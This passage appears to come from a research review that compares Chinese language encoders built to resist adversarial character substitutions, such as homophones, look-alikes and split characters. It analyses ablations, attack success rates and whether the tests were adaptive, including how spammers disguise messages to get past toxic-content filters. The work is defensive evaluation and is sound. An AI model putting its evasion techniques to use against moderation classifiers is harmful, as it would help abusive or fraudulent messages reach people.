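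| Version | Clean | Argot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 55.38 | 44.59 | 10.79 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 54.63 | 33.75 | 20.88 |
| Without predicting hidden characters | 54.97 | 39.25 | 15.72 |
| Without the glyph channel | 53.35 | 41.86 | 11.49 |
| Without the phonetic channel | 54.71 | 42.08 | 12.63 |
| Glyph channel without its own pretraining | 53.29 | 40.08 | 13.21 |
| Latin letters grouped into frequent chunks | 55.40 | 35.67 | 19.73 |

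Dropping the contrastive loss lowers the score under the Argot attack by 10.8 points, about four times as much as dropping either channel. The version without this loss presumably still has both channels, which gave little protection on their own.

The 10.8 points probably reflect the combined effect of the contrastive loss and the altered sentences. The altered sentences enter pretraining through that loss, so a model trained only to predict hidden characters would not be trained on them. Su and colleagues also tried keeping the contrastive loss but replacing the altered sentences with SimCSE, a method that produces two versions of a sentence's vector by randomly switching off parts of the network. This rarely helped against the attacks, so the loss seems to need realistic alterations to work. It is less clear whether the alterations would help without the contrastive loss, because no version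 trained on altered text in a simpler way.

The phonetic channel contributed more to robustness than the glyph channel, although both effects are small. Su and colleagues conclude that the glyph channel matters more, because removing it lowers accuracy under Argot by 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the phonetic channel. But removing the glyph channel also lowers accuracy on clean text by 2.0 points, which accounts for most of its loss under attack. Removing the phonetic channel lowers clean accuracy by only 0.7 points.

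No version removes both channels at once. The losses from removing each one separately add up to 5.2 points, but the loss from removing both could be larger if each channel compensates when the other is missing. It could also be smaller, as it was in ChineseBERT's ablation on named entities.

Without separate pretraining of its glyph channel, the model scored 40.08% under Argot, worse than with no images at all. Grouping Latin letters into frequent chunks had an even larger effect. It lowered the score by 8.9 points, probably because changing one letter in a pinyin spelling produces a chunk that was rare or absent in the training data. The method of combining the channels made little difference. Concatenation, as in ChineseBERT, scored 43.84%, within a point of inserting the vectors in one layer.

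Longer pretraining had a larger effect than either channel. The finished RoCBert scored 52.21% under Argot, 7.6 points more than the full model in the ablation. The ablation used TNEWS, the task on which RoCBert led ChineseBERT least, so it is little help in explaining the 21-point lead on ChnSentiCorp. Su and colleagues report one score per version and no measure of variation between training runs.

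### Messages that people had disguised

The toxic-content test is closer to practical use because users wrote the disguises themselves. Su and colleagues combined their 2,000 toxic messages with 2,000 harmless ones and kept a tenth, about 400 messages, for testing. RoCBert classified 87.10% correctly. The best competing model, ERNIE-Gram, which has no sound or shape inputs, scored 85.94%.

RoCBert's lead is about five messages out of 400. With a test set of that size, the choice of messages alone typically shifts a score near 87% by about 1.7 points, so the result is weak evidence that RoCBert is better. ChineseBERT scored 85.52% and BERT 85.11%, a difference of fewer than two messages.

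All the models had been fine-tuned on messages from the same collection, so they had already seen many disguises. Su and colleagues cite this to explain why the differences are so small. Their explanation is consistent with the PmBERT experiment, in which an ordinary BERT nearly caught up once its training text contained similar noise. Labelled examples of current disguises may help a filter more than a specially pretrained encoder, at least until users change their methods.

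Xiong and colleagues used a similar collection of short messages from fraudsters and illegal businesses, again with 2,000 toxic examples and about 400 messages for testing. Adding CHANGE raised RoCBert's F1 from 85.94 to 87.61 and MacBERT's from 84.74 to 87.01. MacBERT with CHANGE scored higher than the original RoCBert without taking pinyin or images as inputs, but a lead of about one point on such a small test set is weak evidence that it is the better model.

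### RoChBert and ChineseBERT under query attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested RoChBert on reviews (ChnSentiCorp and the film-review dataset DMSC), news (THUCNews) and inference (OCNLI). They attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with PWWS, TextBugger and random substitution. The table gives attack success rates with a 20% cap, so lower is better. "BERT-ext" is BERT pretrained with whole-word masking and additional text.

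| Dataset | Attack | BERT | BERT-ext | ChineseBERT | BERT with RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | PWWS | 67.66 | 42.93 | 40.97 | 31.63 |
| | TextBugger | 69.26 | 53.27 | 42.67 | 34.92 |
| DMSC | PWWS | 61.06 | 60.30 | 60.35 | 46.70 |
| | TextBugger | 60.19 | 69.31 | 59.37 | 29.22 |
| THUCNews | PWWS | 25.64 | 21.29 | 23.44 | 5.11 |
| | TextBugger | 43.21 | 29.99 | 36.23 | 9.10 |
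| OCNLI (first sentence) | PWWS | 42.29 | 45.56 | 46.22 | 29.73 |
| | TextBugger | 35.95 | 37.08 | 35.27 | 24.21 |

ChineseBERT was much more robust than BERT on ChnSentiCorp, about the same on DMSC and slightly worse on OCNLI under PWWS. When the attacks targeted the second OCNLI sentence instead, it was slightly worse under both PWWS and TextBugger.

BERT-ext, which was pretrained with whole-word masking and extra text but no pinyin or images, lowered the success rate of PWWS on ChnSentiCorp by 25 points, nearly as much as ChineseBERT did. ChineseBERT beat BERT-ext in four of the eight rows and lost in the other four. Better pretraining could therefore explain most of ChineseBERT's advantage over plain BERT, as the TextFooler results also suggest.

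Adding RoChBert reduced the success rate in every row. Across the four encoders that Zhang and colleagues defended, the average reduction under PWWS and TextBugger was 23 points. The 39.33-point reduction quoted in the paper's abstract is the second-largest of the 32 and comes from BERT-ext on DMSC under TextBugger. Under random substitution, which seldom succeeds within the cap, RoChBert sometimes raised the success rate, as with BERT on ChnSentiCorp, where it rose from 8.19% to 10.98%.

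The abstract also claims that RoChBert does not sacrifice accuracy on clean text. This holds for reviews and news, where BERT's accuracy changed by less than one point, but not for inference. BERT's clean accuracy on OCNLI fell from 71.57% to 67.76% with the PWWS training texts and to 67.34% with those from TextBugger. A single word often decides whether one short sentence follows from another, so training on altered words with unchanged labels may have taught the model to ignore differences that matter. RoChBert was still more accurate under the PWWS attack, at about 48% compared with 41% for BERT and 39% for ChineseBERT, as calculated from each model's clean accuracy and the attack's success rate.

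Spelling correctors did much worse as a defence. In the RoCBert tests, Su and colleagues found that placing a corrector before the best rival models helped only slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy. The corrector that Zhang and colleagues tried left the classifier easier to fool in 28 of 32 comparisons under the PWWS and TextBugger attacks.

### Sound and shape with and without altered training text

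RoChBert's ablation comes closest to separating the effect of the channels from that of the training, because it tests each alone and both together. It uses BERT on the DMSC dataset under the TextBugger attack.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success, no cap | Attack success, 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.02 | 78.75 | 60.19 |
| Graph vectors only | 93.05 | 71.53 | 50.32 |
| Altered training texts only | 93.85 | 68.01 | 48.01 |
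| Both, simply joined | 94.15 | 73.16 | 19.36 |
| Full RoChBert | 92.75 | 36.36 | 29.22 |

With the cap, the graph of similar characters alone lowered the attack success rate by 10 points, and the altered texts alone by 12. Together they lowered it by 41 points, far more than the sum. This would make sense if a classifier learns to use information about similar characters mainly when its training data contain substitutions. That would also explain why ChineseBERT's channels did so little for robustness.

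The evidence for this interaction is thin, however. It comes from one dataset and one attack, on which four undefended encoders ranged from 53.90% to 76.33%, so variation between models can be as large as many of the effects in the table. The full RoChBert was also easier to fool within the cap than the version that only joined the two sources. Zhang and colleagues prefer the full model because it cut the uncapped success rate to less than half. But the uncapped attack had to change 41% of the characters on average to fool the simpler version, so many of its successful texts would be hard to read. The capped rate is more useful for defending a filter against readable messages. Zhang and colleagues also report no version with RoChBert's extra Transformer layers and altered texts but without the graph.

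The CHANGE results also partly separate the sources of the gains. Xiong and colleagues first added candidate characters only during fine-tuning. This raised macro-F1 by an average of 1.0 point across three encoders and two datasets, both under Argot and under an attack that drew its substitutions from CHANGE's own graph. Adding the short pretraining on altered text increased the gains to 2.5 and 2.7 points. These averages come from the paper's tables; its text gives smaller improvements of 1.03 and 1.21.

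More than half of the gain therefore came with the extra pretraining. Removing any one of its three tasks lowered MacBERT's score on TNEWS under Argot by 0.3 to 1.1 points, so no single task was decisive. Again, no version had the pretraining without the candidates.

MacBERT lacks RoCBert's phonetic and glyph channels, but after similar training with CHANGE it did at least as well in two comparisons. Both models scored 54.22 on TNEWS under Argot, and on AFQMC MacBERT scored 64.20 and RoCBert 63.03. Xiong and colleagues write that the improved BERT and MacBERT models still fall behind RoCBert with CHANGE, but MacBERT does not in these two results. An encoder seems to gain little from the channels when it already receives the possible original characters as extra input.

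### Training an ordinary BERT on altered text

An ordinary encoder with no added information about sound or shape can also train on altered text. Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT sentiment classifier on 1,000 shopping reviews from its training set and fine-tuned it on the successful attacks. They then measured attack success on 500 test reviews.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 74.14 | 40.83 |
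| Look-alikes | 43.21 | 30.51 |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 81.20 | 65.05 |
| Words predicted by a language model | 53.67 | 36.10 |
| All four combined | 96.00 | 77.75 |

BERT achieved the 33-point reduction for homophones without a phonetic channel, and this reduction is as large as many of RoChBert's. But the results are not directly comparable, because these attacks had no 20% cap and the homophone attack changed 55% of the text on average. With a limit on how far the meaning could drift, the homophone attack's success rate fell from 49.57% to 35.86%, and the combined attack's fell from 87.50% to 60.34%. The decrease of up to 49.32% reported in the paper's abstract is relative. It refers to the look-alike attack under the same limit, whose success rate fell 15 points, from 31.02% to 15.72%.

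Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they compared RoChBert with ordinary adversarial training on ChnSentiCorp. Adversarial training lowered the capped attack success rate against BERT from 67.66% to 50.27% under PWWS, but only from 69.26% to 64.09% under TextBugger. With RoChBert, the rates were 31.63% under PWWS and 34.92% under TextBugger. This comparison does not show how much the character graph contributed, because RoChBert also trained on the intermediate texts.

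In the RoCBert experiments, adversarial training also helped the best ordinary models considerably. Su and colleagues describe RoCBert without such training as comparable to these adversarially trained models and sometimes better. They note that those models had seen the attack used in the test, whereas RoCBert had not. This is true for the TextFooler and Argot attacks, but RoCBert's pretraining text was generated with the ADV attack. Adversarial training improved RoCBert further, so pretraining had not made fine-tuning on altered text unnecessary.

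The training text has to contain real character changes. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested four methods that make small changes to a model's internal vectors during training instead of altering the text. On TNEWS headlines altered in much the same way as RoCBert's pretraining text, these methods scored between 64.7% and 65.5%, compared with 65.4% for an ordinary BERT, which scored 66.6% on clean headlines. On altered AFQMC questions, all four did worse than BERT. Small shifts in the vectors evidently do not prepare a model for an altered character, whose vector may be far from the original's.

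## Do the gains hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence?

RoCBert, RoChBert and CHANGE all did better than ordinary encoders under attack, but the attacks either predated the defences or were designed by the defences' own developers. An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. None of the three papers includes such an attack, although some of their tests come closer than others.

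### Four kinds of test

Tests differ in what the attacker knows about the model and what access the attacker has to it.

| Test | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts | Nothing about the model under test | Give every model the same altered texts |
| Rerun query attack | The model's outputs | Search afresh for weaknesses in each defended model |
| Defence-aware query attack | The outputs and how the defence works | Search afresh, with substitutes chosen to suit the defence |
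| Whole-model white-box attack | Everything, including the parameters | Calculate how a change affects the token, pinyin and image inputs together |

A fixed set of altered texts is a fair test of how a model handles typing and speech errors, but it is too easy a test of deliberate evasion. Texts altered to fool one model exploit that model's weak points, which differ from those of other models. The headlines that Wang, Pan and colleagues altered in 2020 were much less effective against a second BERT than against the one under attack. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) also studied transferability, the extent to which texts altered to fool one model also fool others, when they attacked seven Chinese models in *Reading is not believing*.

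Rerunning a query attack on each model searches for that model's weak points, but only among the substitutes on the attack's list. An attacker who knew which characters the defence treats as similar and how it obtains their pinyin would build a different list.

A white-box test of these encoders has to change all their inputs together, because replacing 科 with 克 changes the token ID, the image and the pinyin. If a test changed only the token embedding, as the 2020 attack on plain BERT did, the encoder would still receive the old character's image and pinyin, a combination no real text can produce.

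Access to a model's parameters does not help an attacker get past an exact defence. For example, a model with Si and colleagues' NoIndex tokenizer always treats two texts with the same pinyin string identically, whatever the attacker knows. The only way to find out how robust the other defences are is to attack them.

### What a convincing test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the usual definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is final, uses knowledge of every detail of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and change. By this definition, an attack published before the defence cannot be adaptive, even if researchers rerun it on the defended model.

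Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran adaptive attacks on thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of these defences had already survived adaptive attacks by their own developers. The new attacks substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to the level of an undefended model. Developers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

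They advise attacking the whole defence, including any program that processes the input before the classifier, and keeping the attack simple. They also warn that nobody can automate the process, because every defence needs an attack fitted to it.

The study suggests that surviving a few existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will hold against an attacker who adapts to it. It does not show that phonetic and glyph-aware encoders would fail too. The thirteen defences were meant to withstand small numerical changes, such as slight shifts in the pixels of an image, whereas someone altering Chinese text has to swap whole characters and keep the message readable.

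Tramèr and colleagues also judged each of the thirteen defences by its claimed threat model, which always gave the attacker full access. RoCBert and RoChBert claim less. They test against attackers who see only the model's outputs, so the lack of a white-box test does not contradict their claims. The lack of a query attack adapted to the defence is a more serious gap, because such an attack needs no more access than the two papers assume.

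### How the developers ran their attacks

Su and colleagues tested RoCBert with three attacks that they describe as black-box, meaning that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. One, ADV, uses a general language model to choose characters without querying the classifier, so it is effectively a fixed-text test even if it is rerun for each model. The other two, TextFooler and Argot, choose words by querying a classifier, but both date from 2020, two years before RoCBert.

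Su and colleagues call their attacks "black-box", which could mean either that they ran TextFooler and Argot afresh against every model or that they reused one set of texts. Their scores suggest fresh attacks. On ChnSentiCorp, which has two labels, Argot reduced the scores of both BERT and ChineseBERT below what guessing would typically achieve. Texts made to fool only BERT would probably have hurt BERT much more than ChineseBERT. This evidence is indirect, and if the texts came from attacks on another model, RoCBert's lead would be weaker evidence that it withstands an adaptive attacker.

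The toxic messages that users themselves disguised are also fixed texts. These users may well have learned what got past the platform's filter at the time, but they were not trying to get past RoCBert.

The tests of CHANGE were probably easier. Xiong and colleagues list the clean texts, the texts altered with CHANGE's own graph and the Argot texts as three "subdatasets", which suggests that every model received the same altered texts. This would explain why Argot did so much less damage in their study than in the RoCBert paper.

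The texts altered with CHANGE's graph also favour the defence, because CHANGE looks up its candidates in the same graph. If it marks the right position as suspicious, the original character will be among those candidates. This advantage seems to have been small, since CHANGE improved scores almost as much under Argot, which also uses similar sounds and shapes.

Zhang and colleagues clearly reran their attacks for RoChBert, since they report how many characters the attacker had to change to fool each defended model. They also attacked the spelling corrector and classifier together, following the advice to include every processing step. This probably explains why the corrector gave so little protection, since texts altered to fool the classifier alone are easier to correct.

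| Study | Target | Attack | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Pinyin tokenizers | Random homophones | Fixed texts |
| Wang, Xu and Shang | PmBERT, ChineseBERT | Confusions from speech recognition | Fixed texts |
| Su and colleagues | RoCBert, ChineseBERT | ADV; users' own disguises | Fixed texts |
| Su and colleagues | RoCBert, ChineseBERT | TextFooler, Argot | Probably rerun query attacks |
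| Xiong and colleagues | CHANGE, RoCBert | CHANGE's graph; Argot | Probably fixed texts |
| Zhang and colleagues | RoChBert, ChineseBERT | PWWS, TextBugger, random words | Rerun query attacks |
| Wang, Pan and colleagues | Plain BERT | Shifts in the token embeddings | White-box, on a model without pinyin or image inputs |

None of these studies tests a phonetic or glyph-aware encoder against a white-box attack or against a query attack designed with the defence in mind. Outside researchers could run both on RoCBert, because Su and colleagues have published its weights.

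### Capped and uncapped success

Zhang and colleagues report two success rates for each attack. The uncapped rate counts every text that the attack causes to be misclassified, however many characters it changes. The capped rate counts only the texts where the attack succeeds by changing at most 20% of the characters. The table shows both rates for TextBugger on ChnSentiCorp, along with the average share of characters changed in successful uncapped attacks.

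| Model | Uncapped success | Capped success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.45% | 69.26% | 16.12% |
| BERT with ordinary adversarial training | 96.36% | 64.09% | 16.69% |
| ChineseBERT | 93.25% | 42.67% | 23.64% |
| BERT with RoChBert | 64.45% | 34.92% | 20.35% |

Out of 1,000 reviews that BERT with RoChBert classifies correctly, TextBugger can fool it on about 645. About 350 of these require changing no more than a fifth of the characters, and the other 295 require changing more. The attack fails on about 355 reviews, compared with about 25 for plain BERT. RoChBert therefore helps considerably even when there is no limit on how many characters can be changed, but the attack still succeeds on most reviews.

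ChineseBERT, by contrast, lowers the capped rate by 27 points but the uncapped rate by only 4. Without the cap, the attack still nearly always succeeds, but it changes about 26 characters instead of 17 in a review of average length. Ordinary adversarial training has almost no effect on the uncapped rate.

The average in the last column covers only successful attacks, so it can fall when a defence stops all but the easiest attacks, even though the model has become more robust. On THUCNews, for example, RoChBert lowered TextBugger's average from 14.87% to 8.05% while also lowering its success rate.

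An uncapped attack on a short text can succeed by changing only a few characters. The second sentences in OCNLI average 11 characters, so a 20% cap typically allows two changes. With RoChBert, TextBugger's capped success rate on these sentences fell from 47.52% to 36.40%, but its uncapped rate barely changed, from 98.76% to 97.95%. PWWS's uncapped rate rose from 94.77% to 97.83%. The successful attacks changed about a quarter of the characters, or fewer than three per sentence. Attacks would therefore succeed on many of the sentences that RoChBert protects under the cap if the attacker could change one more character.

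### RoChBert's "adaptive settings"

Zhang and colleagues write that RoChBert remains robust "even in adaptive settings". They base this on an experiment in which TextBugger's success rate on THUCNews rose only slightly as they raised the cap on changes in steps from 10% to 50%. But a higher cap lets the attacker make more changes without giving it any more knowledge of the defence. The attack still uses the same kinds of similar-sounding and similar-looking substitutes that RoChBert learned from its graph and training texts.

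The experiment is also weaker evidence about large changes than it seems, because TextBugger was a weak attack on this dataset. The table compares three attacks on BERT with RoChBert, which was trained on texts from TextBugger in each case.

| Attack on THUCNews | Uncapped success | Capped success |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 9.66% | 9.10% |
| PWWS | 81.08% | 6.95% |
| Randomly chosen words | 79.86% | 1.22% |

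Without a cap, replacing randomly chosen words fooled the classifier about eight times as often as TextBugger, which chooses its targets deliberately, so resistance to heavy changes cannot explain TextBugger's low success rate. Its search probably stopped early, since its successful texts had only 8% of their characters changed, compared with 65% for random replacement. Removing the cap raised TextBugger's success rate by only 0.56 points, so increasing the cap from 20% to 50% could hardly have had much effect.

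The same table supports RoChBert within the 20% cap, where all three attacks succeeded on fewer than one text in ten.

Zhang and colleagues present the PWWS and random-word results as a test against unknown attacks, because the classifier had trained only on texts from TextBugger. On ChnSentiCorp, PWWS had a capped success rate of 28.06% against the classifier trained on TextBugger texts and 31.63% against the one trained on PWWS texts. On DMSC, the rates were 27.27% and 46.70%. Training on TextBugger texts therefore protected better against PWWS on both datasets than training on PWWS texts did. However, the classifier had already trained on the same kinds of substitute, so only the search method was new to it.

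Reporting each attack separately also understates the risk. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends trying many attacks on each input and counting the defence as beaten if any of them works. For the RoChBert classifier trained on TextBugger texts, the capped success rates on ChnSentiCorp were 34.92% for TextBugger, 28.06% for PWWS and 3.48% for random words. An attacker who tried all three would succeed on between 34.92% of reviews, if the other two attacks worked only where TextBugger did, and 66.46%, if no two attacks worked on the same review. The attacker would not need to know how RoChBert works.

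### Later attack papers

Two Chinese papers from 2025 tested new attacks on ordinary models rather than on the encoders built to resist such attacks. Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, attacked BERT and two older kinds of neural network, lowering accuracy by at least 63.84 percentage points. "Adaptive" in their title means that the search adjusts itself to different requirements, not that it adapts to a defence.

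Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa, neither of which has sound or shape inputs. Against BERT, their attack succeeded on 63.7% of online shopping reviews before adversarial training and 46.5% after it. The average share of the text changed rose from 16.6% to 17.9%, which suggests that they made new altered texts for the retrained model. The result gives a reference point for how much an ordinary encoder can gain from training alone, but it does not show whether RoCBert or ChineseBERT would have done better.

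### Does readability limit the attacker?

Defenders can reasonably argue that the capped rate matters in practice, rather than the uncapped figures, because an evader has no use for a message that people cannot read. Zhang and colleagues set the 20% cap to keep the altered texts readable, and Su and colleagues chose an even lower limit for RoCBert's training text.

The human tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues support a cap of about this size. Their attack changed between 15% and 18% of the text, depending on the dataset. On hotel reviews, the changes lowered people's accuracy from 97.0% to 94.6% and BERT's from 94.5% to 32.3%. On the other three datasets, people lost between 1.2 and 2.2 points. Choosing a label is easier than recovering every word, but the results show that attacks under the cap can make a model misclassify text that people still label correctly. RoChBert's 34.92% on ChnSentiCorp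 is therefore a practical weakness, even by the defenders' own standard.

The evidence that texts become unreadable above the cap is weaker, because the modification rate counts changed characters but doesn't measure how easily a reader can recover them. In Yue and colleagues' study, native speakers recovered disguised idioms with a modification rate of 100%, although they knew they were looking for an idiom, which a reader of spam would not. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* reports that people also understood texts altered through chains of associations between characters, even though these texts misled language models. A cap on the number of changed characters can therefore exclude readable texts.

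In another respect, these tests give the attacker too much access. PWWS tries every candidate for every word, so a review with 60 words and 40 candidates for each could require 2,400 queries before the attack chooses its first change. It also needs to see how the classifier's confidence changes. A commercial filter might reveal only whether it blocked the message, and might suspend an account after a few dozen attempts. Spammers can partly compensate by sharing the disguises that work and using them in thousands of messages. They can also rewrite a message completely, which limits on changed characters don't account for.

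## Do these encoders resist kinds of perturbation they were not trained on?

Someone who finds that a filter recognises homophones can switch to another disguise, such as an emoji or an abbreviation. Developers often report that their models withstand "unknown" attacks, but they use "unknown" for three different tests.

| What is new in the test | Example for a model trained on homophones |
|---|---|
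| Search method | Another program chooses which words to disguise, but uses the same list of homophones |
| Substitutes | 柯 replaces 科, a pair of homophones that never occurred in training |
| Perturbation type | 禾斗 replaces 科, although no training text contained a split character |

A model can cope with a new search method by memorising the list of substitutes. To handle substitutes that aren't on the list, it has to learn a rule, such as that characters with the same pinyin may stand for the same word. A held-out perturbation type is harder still, because the rule for homophones doesn't help with split characters.

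Even new substitutes, without a new kind of perturbation, are difficult for these models. In the spelling-correction test by Zhang and colleagues, BERT's performance fell by more than half when the training data no longer contained the tested error pairs, and ChineseBERT did no better. Training on correction also added little to BERT's information about character shape, raising the accuracy of the probe for shared components only from 75.2% to 75.6%.

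### RoCBert's "zeroshot" results

Su and colleagues call their five-task results a test of "zeroshot generalization to unknown attacks" because fine-tuning used only clean text, but RoCBert's pretraining had already included homophones, look-alikes, split characters and synonyms. ADV, one of the test attacks, also generated the pretraining text, so only the sentences are new in that test. Argot uses a new search method and probably some new character pairs, but it also relies on similar sounds and shapes. TextFooler uses synonyms, which pretraining had included only for nouns and adjectives, so replacing a verb would be a new example of a familiar kind of substitution.

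The description fits ChineseBERT better. Its pretraining included no deliberately disguised text, so it covered almost none of the perturbations in ADV. The table gives the base models' accuracy under ADV.

| Task | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 58.57 | 60.07 | 81.62 |
| TNEWS | 53.76 | 55.74 | 57.14 |
| AFQMC | 72.04 | 72.59 | 74.11 |
| CSL | 78.28 | 78.69 | 82.56 |
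| CMNLI | 69.57 | 72.27 | 74.14 |

ChineseBERT beats BERT by 0.4 to 2.7 points, and RoCBert, which was trained on these alterations, beats BERT by 2.1 to 23.1. The models also differ in the amount of pretraining text, so the table does not show how much of the gap comes from training on the alterations. It suggests that pinyin and images give little protection against alterations a model was not trained on. However, ADV mixes nine alterations, and pinyin and images may help with only some of them.

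### RoChBert and new search methods

Zhang and colleagues tested a RoChBert classifier trained on TextBugger texts against "unknown" attacks that were new only in their search method. The table compares the attack success rates for this classifier and plain BERT on all four datasets.

| Attack | Dataset | BERT, no cap | RoChBert, no cap | BERT, 20% cap | RoChBert, 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
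| PWWS | ChnSentiCorp | 83.62 | 64.87 | 67.66 | 28.06 |
| | DMSC | 76.70 | 63.20 | 61.06 | 27.27 |
| | THUCNews | 81.31 | 81.08 | 25.64 | 6.95 |
| | OCNLI | 58.68 | 43.80 | 42.29 | 30.55 |
| Random words | ChnSentiCorp | 52.77 | 41.88 | 8.19 | 3.48 |
| | DMSC | 56.31 | 51.51 | 7.66 | 7.03 |
| | THUCNews | 80.59 | 79.86 | 2.56 | 1.22 |
| | OCNLI | 40.08 | 27.81 | 10.06 | 8.93 |

Within the cap, RoChBert lowered the success rate of PWWS by 12 to 40 percentage points. On THUCNews, the capped rate fell from 25.64% to 6.95%, but the uncapped rate barely changed. Without the cap, PWWS still fooled the classifier on four in five articles, though it had to change an average of 62% of the characters instead of 45%, or about 116 characters instead of 84 in an article of average length.

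A second classifier, trained on PWWS texts, had an uncapped rate of 66.35% on THUCNews. Familiarity with the search method therefore improved the uncapped rate by 15 points, but the capped rate by less than 2. On OCNLI, it barely changed either rate.

The English version of PWWS replaces words with synonyms and names with similar names. If Zhang and colleagues had kept the synonyms in their Chinese version, the same experiment would have tested a kind of perturbation not used in training.

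### What RoChBert leaves out

RoChBert does not cover split characters, inserted symbols or synonyms, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests of all three to future work. They argue that synonyms seldom fool a model that reads single characters, and that adversarial training easily stops the synonym attacks that do work.

Other results contradict both claims about synonyms. In the RoCBert tests, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on CMNLI from 80.53% to 50.21% while changing at most a fifth of the text. The dictionary-synonym attack by Liu and colleagues still succeeded 65% of the time after adversarial training. However, Liu and colleagues read the altered texts and found that most models withstood common synonyms. Successful attacks often used distant, unusual synonyms that did not fit the sentence, and this attack scored lowest for fluency and for keeping the meaning. An evader who wants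 to be understood would therefore gain less from synonyms than the success rate suggests.

Chinese internet users also use more disguises than RoChBert's list includes. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eight: look-alikes, splitting, traditional characters, full pinyin, pinyin initials, homophones, shuffled characters and emoji. RoChBert's training covered two of these. RoCBert's pretraining covered five, if its swapping of neighbouring characters counts as shuffling, but not pinyin initials, emoji or, as a separate type, traditional characters. Yang and colleagues warn that their list may miss disguises not yet invented.

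### READIN: errors that people made

Ordinary typing and speech produce several types of error at once. In *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to retype or read aloud the test sentences of four datasets, which cover question matching (AFQMC), reading comprehension (CMRC2018), turning questions into database queries (CSpider) and translation into English (WMT2021). They left the training data clean.

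Three people typed each sentence, each with a different pinyin input program. They had to type about 40 characters a minute and could not correct mistakes afterwards. For the spoken version, Si and colleagues recruited ten speakers aged between 32 and 64 from places as far apart as Heilongjiang in the north-east and Sichuan in the south-west. Three of them read each sentence into mobile phones, speaking Mandarin in their own accents with ordinary background noise, and a commercial speech recogniser transcribed the recordings.

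One original question was 花呗怎么不能提额了 ("Why can't I raise my quota on HuaBei?", a credit service). A typist wanted 提额 (*tí é*) but got the single character 贴 (*tiē*), which is typed with the same letters. A speaker pronounced 花 (*huā*) with a falling tone, and the speech recogniser transcribed it as 画 (*huà*). On AFQMC, the average character error rate was 18.8% for the typed versions and 30.9% for the spoken versions.

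Human errors look different from computer-generated ones. Si and colleagues showed two judges pairs of sentences, one with human errors and one with random homophones, and asked which was more likely to occur in real use. The judges chose the sentence with human errors 87.5% of the time for typed errors and 86.3% for spoken ones. A program might replace only the second character of 病毒 (virus), whereas people tend to get the whole word wrong.

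Because each sentence has three versions, READIN reports two scores. If *p* is a model's score on version *j* of sentence *i*, and there are *N* sentences, then

average = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ₁ + *p*ᵢ₂ + *p*ᵢ₃)/3

worst case = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min(*p*ᵢ₁, *p*ᵢ₂, *p*ᵢ₃)

A model that answers correctly for two of the three typists gets two thirds of a point on the average score and zero on the worst-case score.

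Si and colleagues compared a BERT with a conventional tokenizer and one with their pinyin tokenizer. They also trained each on extra copies of the training examples in which characters were replaced with random homophones. The table gives accuracy on positive AFQMC pairs, which are pairs of questions that mean the same thing.

| Model | Clean | Typed, average | Typed, worst | Spoken, average | Spoken, worst |
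|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tokenizer | 75.81 | 49.63 | 22.03 | 42.21 | 19.31 |
| with homophone training | 69.76 | 49.39 | 25.67 | 46.35 | 22.97 |
| Pinyin tokenizer | 73.99 | 50.88 | 23.42 | 45.24 | 21.21 |
| with homophone training | 73.73 | 54.16 | 29.43 | 52.93 | 28.06 |

Without homophone training, the pinyin tokenizer gained only 1.25 points on typed text, partly because of how the errors arose. Si and colleagues checked recordings of people typing 240 sentences and sorted the errors by cause, as follows.

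| | Typed the full pinyin | Typed only initials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 29.8% | 14.3% |
| Right letters, wrong word chosen | 39.3% | 16.7% |

In 44% of cases the typist entered the wrong letters, so the result may not sound like the intended word. Correct initials can also produce a different sound, as when one typist entered *yjl* for 要尽力 (*yào jìn lì*, must do one's best) and chose 药剂量 (*yào jì liàng*, dosage). Only the 39.3% of cases with full, correct pinyin are sure to keep the intended syllables, and even these can differ in tone, because people normally type pinyin without tones.

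Another possible reason is the version of the tokenizer, which the paper does not specify. *READIN* calls the tokenizer robust to homophone errors, but this is true only of the NoIndex version. For that version, homophone training would mostly have added duplicate examples, so the gains from this training (3.3 points on typed text and 7.7 on spoken text) are easier to explain if Si and colleagues used the version with numbers.

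Scores on positive pairs can also mislead. The score of RoBERTa, another ordinary encoder, fell from 78.92% to 42.75% on positive pairs when the questions contained typing errors, but rose from 65.75% to 81.87% on negative pairs, which have different meanings. Si and colleagues explain that the models treat shared words as a sign that two questions mean the same thing. Typing errors reduce the number of shared words, so the models answer "different" more often, which is wrong for positive pairs and right for negative ones.

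A model could look robust on positive pairs because it tends to answer "same". For MacBERT, homophone training raised accuracy on spoken positive pairs from 26.68% to 45.44%, but lowered it on negative ones from 87.88% to 75.68%. Si and colleagues report no results on negative pairs for the two tokenizers, so a similar shift towards "same" may account for some of the tokenizers' gains.

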